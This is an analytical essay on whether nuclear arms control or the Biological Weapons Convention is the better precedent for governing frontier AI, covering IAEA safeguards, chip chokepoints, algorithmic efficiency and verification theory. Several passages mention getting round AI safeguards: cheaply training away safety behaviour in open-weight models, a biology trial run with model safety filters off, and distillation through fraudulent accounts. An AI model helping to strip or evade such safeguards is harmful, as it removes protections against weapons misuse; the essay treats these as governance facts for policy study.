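# Biotechnology or the atomic bomb: which is the closer historical precedent for AI?

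## The two precedents and what each is supposed to teach

No international treaty yet limits how far states or companies may develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who want one usually start with a technology that governments have already tried to control, most often nuclear weapons. The nuclear analogy is the claim that the history and control of nuclear weapons is the best guide to governing AI. Fewer writers prefer the biotechnology analogy, the claim that the life sciences and the attempt to ban biological weapons are the better guide.

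Both fields are dual-use, meaning they have peaceful uses as well as harmful or military ones, and each has a treaty that nearly every state has joined. But the treaties work so differently that what someone expects from an agreement on AI depends largely on which precedent they choose.

### How the nuclear regime works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is at the centre of the regime. States agreed it in 1968, and it now has 191 members, according to Arab News' *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*. Five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate towards giving them up. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspection of their civilian nuclear programmes. In exchange, they may use nuclear power, which a speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*,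 a talk on a proposed AI treaty, describes as a sort of compensation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, carries out the inspections. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) traces the agency to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and dates its founding to 1957. The IAEA's checks on civilian programmes are called safeguards. A government declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit the power plants and research reactors, compare the material with the declaration, and look for any that is missing or undeclared. The method depends on the physics of the material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to make, and Afina and Lewis point out that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces of them.

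Fissile material is a chokepoint, meaning an input that is indispensable, scarce and visible enough for someone to control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the whole non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, and cartels last only while their members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

The regime's record is good but imperfect. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. According to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, only ten have ever acquired it, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The treaty was not the only reason, since governments also agreed test bans and limits on exports of nuclear material and missiles. Vermeer also accepts that Atoms for Peace probably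 sped up the spread of weapons, though it produced much of the system for containing them. Safeguards failed in Iraq in the late 1980s and did not stop North Korea. In 2023 Afina and Lewis counted Iran, "thus far", as a case where the agency had helped to prevent a bomb. Two years later Israel and the United States attacked the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors can warn of a problem, but governments decide how to respond.

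### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is more sweeping. It bans developing, making and holding biological weapons, and no privileged class of states may keep theirs. But it has no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) contrasts it with the nuclear and chemical regimes because it relies on members' commitments and the information they volunteer, with no central body to do the work of the IAEA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, adds that the convention has no useful means of enforcement and very little money.

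People can draw two opposite lessons from the biotechnology precedent. In the middle of the Cold War, rivals agreed to give up biological weapons, and civilian biology went on to flourish, which gives hope to people who want a ban on dangerous AI. But one of those rivals, the Soviet Union, then ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty, which raises doubts about how anyone would enforce such a ban. The nuclear precedent has a more uniform lesson, which is to find the scarce input, keep count of it, and give countries a reason to accept the counting.

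### What it takes to build a frontier AI system

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. To build one, researchers write a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical values, called weights, and run it over an enormous amount of data, much of it text, images and computer code. The program predicts a missing piece of the data, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the weights encode what the system has learned. Further training teaches the system to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

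The ingredients of an AI system are compute (the processing power used to train and run it), data, algorithms and skilled staff, and the product is a computer file. Chips are far easier to withhold from a rival than the other ingredients, because data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy and staff can change employers. The supply chain for advanced chips was narrow in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. NVIDIA dominated their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated their manufacture, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Klyman and Piliero (2024), who are sceptical of the nuclear analogy, concede in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that an advanced model needs a finite physical input just as a bomb does. They put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds. AI Frontiers gives the parallel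 less weight, citing large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China and the prospect that Chinese firms will catch up.

The comparison to uranium does not extend to the weights. A company can keep them on its own machines and sell access to the system, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and run. Users can then cheaply remove the safety training with a little more training, as Klyman and Piliero note, and nobody can recall the copies. A government that steals the weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one that steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium.

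### How common the nuclear analogy is

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that paired artificial intelligence with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "IAEA". She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that invoked the analogy without examining any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only called for existing law to cover AI weapons. After she added some works from reference lists, the final set contained 43.

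Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology. These works study the period around 1945, when physicists saw the bomb coming and governments first argued over who should control it. A favourite episode is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to hand all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to treat any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead the same way.
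- International security and strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, rework the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a dash for superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.
- International institutions and agreements, above all an "IAEA for AI". Most of these analyses dwell on the agency's limits as well as its uses. Sastry and colleagues treat advanced chips as the nearest thing to fissile material, but grant that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.
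- Domestic safety regulation. Here the model is the nuclear power station, whose operator has to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Forty-three works is a sizeable literature, but the count is limited evidence that the nuclear analogy dominates, because the search used nuclear terms and would have missed any paper that compared AI only with biology. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent search for biology. Hatz, drawing on other reviews as well, judges that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. This fits what public figures propose. Sam Altman of OpenAI, António Guterres of the United Nations and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all held up the IAEA as an example. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that the IAEA is a useful model because an agreement against unauthorised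 projects to build human-level AI needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying, and the IAEA already has a working method.

Hatz's central finding is that many writers use the nuclear analogy in ways that do not require the two technologies to be much alike. She does not dispute critics' objections that AI is software, moves fast and belongs mostly to private firms. Writers use the analogy as a source of vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, and to warn of approaches that failed. They also use it to make radical proposals thinkable, since serious people once put equally radical ones to Churchill and Roosevelt. Some supporters already limit the comparison in this way. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics" and adds that AI spreads far more easily.

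This defence is a good one, and supporters of the biological precedent can use it too, but only up to a point. Borrowing another field's vocabulary requires very little likeness between the fields, but forecasting from one to the other requires much more. Anyone who argues that a treaty on AI will go unenforced because the BWC did has to show that whatever weakened the BWC is also present in AI.

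### Who proposes biology, and how much of it

Few people explicitly defend the full claim that biology is the right model for AI and nuclear weapons the wrong one. The clearest defender is Javorsky, in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, written for the technology site Gizmodo in 2023. Javorsky is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that year's open letter for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Her argument is mostly about the order of events. The public first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb, accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima followed, and nuclear power never recovered its reputation. In biology, she argues, the superpowers saw that these "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible" technologies threatened everyone and banned the weapons. Research then developed under strict standards and eventually produced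 mRNA vaccines at record speed.

Javorsky presents the Biological Weapons Convention as a plain success and a model, but doesn't mention that it has no inspectors or that the Soviet Union violated it, which is a serious omission. The ban also probably had little to do with the good conduct of civilian biology, since drug regulation is older than the treaty and would surely have grown without it.

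*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, written by Allen and Chan for the Belfer Center in 2017, includes biotechnology among four earlier cases of transformative military technology, alongside nuclear, aerospace and cyber. Allen and Chan drew lessons from all four for American policy, which they wanted to preserve the country's technological lead, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They studied how a single government managed each technology rather than how rival states could bind one another.

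Klyman and Piliero come closer to the full claim. They hold that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, and suggest policymakers look to cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead. They argue that governments can restrain conduct even where they cannot contain a technology, as when Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They are tentative about biology, saying the BWC offers a model that "may be feasible" for AI while admitting that it has no inspection agency. They then suggest sorting laboratories into tiers of concern and having one agency authorise laboratories and another close them. These measures resemble national laboratory regulation more than anything in the BWC.

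Rejecting the nuclear model is a weaker but more popular position. Afina and Lewis think IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI because it is intangible and general-purpose. They recommend parts of biology as models, including drug approval, the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food, and the regulation of gene editing and embryo research. All of these govern civilian products and practices, and their model for an international body is the UN's climate science panel. AI Frontiers also prefers drug regulation, along with civil aviation, telecommunications and the law of the sea. Neither proposes the ban on biological weapons as a precedent. The treaty talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* cites that ban, along with the NPT and the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but only as proof that states have done comparable things before.

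Vermeer argues that the nuclear model may suit AI if dangerous AI takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes easy to build, he thinks genetic engineering may be the better model. But he deliberately excludes biological weapons, classes the remaining genetic engineering as not dual-use, and observes that it nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, that existing law covers. On this reading, biology is easier to govern than AI, and without weapons it loses much of its resemblance to AI, which weakens the biotechnology analogy.

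### Four likenesses and a test for each

Most of the case for biology comes from complaints about the nuclear model. Each is about a feature that AI has, the bomb lacks, and the life sciences seem to share. Together, the complaints amount to four claims.

- Knowledge is diffuse. Methods circulate in print and trained people work in many countries, so no government holds a monopoly that it could guard.
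- The same research serves good and harmful ends. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists to find new drugs and could help a terrorist to make a neurotoxin, with no separate mode for the harmful use.
- Verification is weak. Neither a laboratory nor a data centre gives off anything like the signature of enriched uranium, and a cheat has a fair chance of escaping notice.
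- Civilians dominate. In 2023, by Klyman and Piliero's figures, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

A list of similarities like this proves little by itself. Computer encryption also spread easily and had both military and commercial uses, yet nobody concludes that AI will repeat its history in every detail. For each similarity, we need to ask whether AI really shares the feature and whether the feature caused what happened in biology: a ban without inspectors and a large covert programme (a state's secret work in breach of an agreement it has joined).

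The causal question is the harder of the two. If the BWC has no inspectors because nobody could design an inspection able to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, an AI treaty might face the same difficulty. But according to Arab News, another common belief in 1972 was that germ weapons were of little use because they could blow back on the side that released them. If governments skipped inspection because they thought they were giving up something nearly worthless, the precedent is much less relevant to AI, which no major power regards as worthless. The four claims also depend on one another. If verification is weak only because the knowledge is diffuse and the research dual-use, weak verification should not count as separate evidence. And civilian dominance may be a real similarity between biotechnology and AI but explain nothing about the breach, since a state broke the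 treaty.

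## How the knowledge spreads and what remains scarce

Building a weapon or a frontier AI system requires published knowledge, physical inputs and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person because written instructions don't convey it. A technology can still be easy to control when knowledge about it is widely published, if the skill or the materials are scarce. So even if AI's published knowledge is as widespread as biology's, that alone doesn't determine how easily AI will spread.

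### Why the bomb depends on its material

In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design an atomic bomb from public sources. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Even then, a capable graduate could work out the ideas but could not get the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, spent more than four-fifths of its budget on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced these materials, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb.

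Bomb-making also takes skill. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that it takes so much tacit knowledge that a country could lose the ability if a generation stopped practising. But even superb designers cannot build a bomb without fissile material. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope that a bomb needs, plutonium barely exists in nature, and producing enough of either requires large-scale industry. AI Frontiers calls such an input "excludable", meaning that those who hold it can keep it from everyone else. This is why IAEA safeguards track material rather than ideas.

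### Biology is easy to read about and hard to do

Biology has no scarce material equivalent to plutonium. Living things multiply, universities and hospitals everywhere own the equipment, and journals publish methods in detail. Many people have therefore concluded that almost any state, and many terrorists, could make biological weapons.

The record of bioweapons programmes is less alarming, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied the large American and Soviet programmes and smaller covert ones, including those of Iraq and South Africa. In her account, scientists with the right documents and equipment often failed to reproduce a result because the people who first achieved it knew things they had never written down. When the Soviet Union moved work from one plant to another, it had to move experienced staff too. Secrecy made the problem worse,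 because dividing a programme into sealed compartments to prevent leaks also stopped colleagues from helping one another.

Her cases include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, university-trained scientists and its own laboratories in the early 1990s. Its members spent several years trying to make biological weapons and released the results in and around Tokyo, but investigators have not traced any deaths to those releases. The cult did better with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. One badly run cult can't establish a general rule, but in this case access to the open literature and the ability to buy equipment were not enough to produce an effective biological weapon.

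The need for tacit knowledge hinders a cult more than a state. A government that can employ thousands of scientists for decades can develop the skill it lacks, as the Soviet Union did. Treaties are signed by governments, so they apply to the actors that this obstacle hinders less.

AI might lower the obstacle for everyone else. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched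 off. The other 76 had only the internet. Five tasks represented the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus was not known to cause disease. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

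Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was well within chance. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored.

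These results are weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one. Developers have since released much stronger models.

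The trial's evidence on tacit knowledge is also mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn bench skills by watching others. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard for that reason, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Five novices with neither AI nor a teacher completed the whole central sequence. But they worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped and did not have to join the stages into one project, so the trial did not test the organisational difficulties that Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. Tacit knowledge is probably a real barrier in biology, but a lower one than her cases alone suggest.

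### How far behind the open models are

AI developers need tacit knowledge too. Keeping a training run going on thousands of chips for months takes experience that few people have, and much of it isn't in published papers. One way to judge how far the skill has spread is to measure how long open-weight models take to match a leading company's model after its release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached a given score on a broad index of tests and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Most of the flagship open-weight releases it lists since 2024 were two to six months behind. The leading open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. Amazon's Ergo,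 the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives similar figures. Open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag was longer for hacking, where Epoch put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months for an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and had measured six to ten months for its predecessors. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

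The general figures for how far open models lag may be too low. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that these tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka acknowledges that companies also hold unreleased models that are better than any they sell. Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate still gives a head start of only eight months. Nuclear weapons did not spread nearly that fast, and most countries never built one.

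Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, may be part of the explanation. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but it also lets a competitor copy some of a model's ability without stealing the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's count of suspect exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

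Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account needs some caution. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, agrees that distillation contributed little to that model, and credits Moonshot with scaling up known methods well. But anonymous sources familiar with Moonshot and its rival Z.AI, also called Zhipu, told reporters that stronger safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, which suggests that distillation had helped them. One source added that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

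In a written response for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, takes a great deal of compute, and a developer can't get that compute by asking another company's model questions.

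### Whether chips are AI's uranium

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that compute is the best place to stop dangerous AI, because the supply chain for chips is narrow and regulators can measure the compute in a training run before anyone knows what the model can do. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. The paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine built-in limits on chips, controls on production and export, and a global chip register, which would also help to reveal violations. It accepts that some of the hardware is not ready.

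Compute is unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

AI Frontiers denies that this makes chips an excludable input. It points to smuggling and China's likely catch-up, and argues that export controls only delay other countries because they give them a reason to develop substitutes. It adds that better algorithms can make up for missing chips, and that models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. It also argues that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance, so a country with second-best chips loses much less than one without plutonium.

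Events have tested the article since it appeared in June 2025. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to require licences for overseas data centres that provide these companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told reporters that the company, which relies on rented computing, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign access. The person also said that capacity within China could not fill the gap. Z.AI's next flagship model was already late, and the rule could delay it into 2027.

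Restricting access to chips therefore does hurt China, whose own substitutes remain weak. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Tom's Hardware expects the chip rules and the safeguards against distillation together to make Chinese models lag by up to nine months, compared with three to six before. A nine-month delay for each new nuclear state would not count as successful non-proliferation.

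Chinese developers have also begun to replace foreign chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether they can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign controls over time. AI Frontiers is therefore wrong to say that AI has no input that can be withheld, but probably right that the exclusion is temporary.

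Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work, though, because they are one country's measures against a rival that is trying to escape them. Under an agreement that included the United States and China, the governments with the most influence over chip production would be trying to enforce the same limit. Huawei's growth would then make China's consent more necessary, but it would not make the chokepoint useless.

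### How a limit on compute wears away

Improving algorithmic efficiency is a harder problem because it would weaken even a perfect system of chip control. As researchers find better methods, a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. Suppose training a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the requirement after three years is 27 times smaller, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the requirement is 216 times smaller, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

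The threshold in the new American rule shows how much this matters. The last column below assumes that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job.

| Case | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 53 years |
| In three years, at threefold a year | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 2 years |
| In three years, at sixfold a year | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | about 3 months |

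A cluster that is harmless today could therefore later train the same model in a few months. Proposals for a fixed ceiling on training compute face the same difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as one possible starting point, and the model imagined here would take fifty times that much to train today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model under that ceiling after about three and a half years. If it falls sixfold a year, that would take little more than two years.

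Nobody knows the true rate well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Threefold is therefore close to the central estimate, and sixfold is slightly above the top of the range. Over three years, the total saving could be as little as sixfold or as much as 150-fold. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

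The compute used to reach a given level of ability varies even more between individual models. In data from Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 147.4 on a general index of ability. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 86 times less. That gap does not measure the rate of progress, because Grok 4 probably used far more compute than it needed. GPT-5 outscored it within a month on what Epoch guesses was much less compute. Epoch also marks the Grok figure as speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may owe something to distillation. But an inspector who knew only the FLOP counts would have badly misjudged the two models' relative ability.

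Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that experts regularly lower the limit, using tests of ability to decide how far. This could work for a while, but each reduction would subject more ordinary civilian data centres to inspection, and the inspections would become more expensive and less welcome.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. A chain reaction sustains itself only if enough of the neutrons from each splitting nucleus hit other nuclei before they escape, and too many escape if the piece of plutonium is too small. The number of neutrons and their chance of hitting a nucleus depend on properties of the atom that engineers cannot improve. Good design reduces the amount required, but only within limits. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA still uses 8 kilograms as the amount at which it cannot rule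 out that a bomb could be made. Some specialists want a lower figure, but they differ from the IAEA only by a factor of several. If the requirement had fallen threefold a year from 1945, a bomb would have needed less than a gram by 1953.

Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants used. This made the material cheaper, but the amount needed for a bomb barely changed. In AI, better chips are making computation cheaper, and the amount needed to reach a given capability is also shrinking.

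How much efficiency gains weaken the case for controlling chips depends on which systems are dangerous. If the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced, chips remain a good chokepoint, because the leaders also benefit from efficiency and still need the most compute to stay ahead. If it begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, chip controls can only delay many others in reaching that level.

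### Training and copying are different problems

Training a frontier model resembles building a bomb in the way that matters most for control. In both cases, the knowledge is widespread, but few can obtain enough of a necessary physical input. The resemblance is strongest for the newest models and weakens as they age.

Copying a finished model looks more like biology, where one sample can become any number, but the comparison understates how easily skill spreads with AI. Someone who downloads a model gets much of its developers' skill in the file, while a scientist who reads a paper, or even obtains a sample, still lacks the skill of the people who produced it. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could create working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users.

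Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, but a single copy needs only modest hardware, and that requirement is falling. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

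## Telling a weapon from peaceful work

An inspector who finds a building full of chips still has to work out what they are for. Biology and nuclear technology both pose a similar problem, since the same biological research can do good or harm, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. Supporters of the biotechnology analogy often treat this as a difficulty that AI shares with biology but not with the bomb. But the Arms Control Association's *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* says that nuclear technology had "enormous dual-use implications" and distinguishes biology mainly by how fast it grows and spreads.

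Rockets, ships and explosives also have civilian uses. In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian use. The label "dual-use" therefore can't explain why nuclear technology got inspectors and biology did not. They replace the label with two scales.

### Two scales in place of one label

Each side in an arms control agreement needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but what it reveals about itself may help a rival attack it or copy its industry. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology's distinguishability determines how much information the parties need, while its integration determines how much damage that information could do.

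Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether engineers develop them by different routes, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to turn one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships, which have no heavy armour or large guns and can't be fitted with them quickly. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a government can cheat by passing off military work as civilian, so its rivals need better spying or closer inspection.

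Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is highest when a technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Suppose inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making armed drones. They may also learn how its commercial drones are powered, which would interest a competitor, and how much the factory could produce for the army in a war, which would interest an enemy. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn much less about anything outside the nuclear programme. In 1967 West German officials worried that the NPT would let Soviet inspectors steal nuclear know-how, but they mentioned no security risk outside the nuclear programme.

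Combining the two scales gives four cells.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Little integrated** | Permissive zone: technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Detection constraint: parties need close inspection and can tolerate it (nuclear technology) |
| **Widely integrated** | Disclosure constraint: parties can't tolerate much inspection but need little (warships, aircraft) | Dead zone: parties need close inspection but can't tolerate it (cyber weapons, biology after 1953) |

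Vaynman and Volpe treat technology as one of several influences on whether states agree. They make their predictions with the others held equal, including the balance of power and domestic politics.

### How well the theory fits the record

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some technologies moved between cells over time, so there were 29 episodes in all. They rated each episode on both scales using historical evidence, then looked at which agreements states reached, which talks failed, and what negotiators said about monitoring. They found strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. They already knew how each episode had turned out, so this is weaker evidence than 23 correct forecasts would be.

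The most persuasive cases are those in which a technology's military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the talks failed when the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. Better spy satellites and a more even nuclear balance probably helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the growing differences between missiles and space rockets.

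By contrast, as satellites became more versatile and more common, the superpowers failed three times to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

Peaceful nuclear work has remained hard to tell from weapons work. An American official observed in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear plant but could seldom tell what went on inside without inspecting it. But nuclear technology has also remained expensive, limited in its uses and usually separate from other industry, so governments let IAEA inspectors in.

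In biology after 1953, when DNA's structure was discovered, weapons work is just as hard to tell from peaceful work. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same microbes and equipment. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate biology's military integration as low, because the weapons belonged to small, specialised programmes, but its civilian integration as high. They put biology in the dead zone because, they argue, companies had valuable secrets to protect.

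This is the only episode for which they rate the support for their theory as just "moderate". The theory implies that states should hardly ever reach agreement in the dead zone, yet most of the world joined the BWC. They reply that the treaty had no means of verification, that the Soviet Union broke it in ways others struggled to detect, and that a later attempt to add inspections failed. They attribute the signing to other causes. The United States saw little military value in germ weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

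"Moderate" may still be generous. States negotiated the BWC between 1968 and 1971. According to the appendix, commercial interest in genetic engineering grew after a 1973 technique let scientists cut and recombine DNA, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. The treaty's drafters knew that biology was spreading through science and industry, and drug companies already ran large fermentation plants, but most of the secrets that later made inspection unwelcome did not yet exist. The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors and the low value Washington placed on the weapons better explain why the treaty left out inspections. Integration is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody has managed to add them since.

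The placement also depends partly on judgment. Chemical technology has the same ratings as biology, but Vaynman and Volpe put it in the same cell as nuclear technology because the chemical industry accepted inspections. When military and civilian integration differ, we can't tell in advance from the theory which will matter more.

### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect any sign of military purpose to be hidden in a system's code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse, because the same algorithms could reveal information about their other weapons and their companies' products. Volpe's essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) also puts AI foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other systems, in the dead zone with biotechnology.

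This prediction comes from the theory and was not tested, because none of the 29 episodes concerns AI. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components, means of production, and technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. In the appendix, they give rough ratings to some of the excluded technologies. They rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, which would put them in the dead zone.

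Vaynman and Volpe had good reason to exclude these technologies. States had never seriously considered treaties to limit them and had little to gain from such treaties, so counting the absence of treaties would have made the theory look better supported than it was. For the same reason, the lack of a treaty on computers is poor evidence that states could not agree on one for AI if they came to fear it enough.

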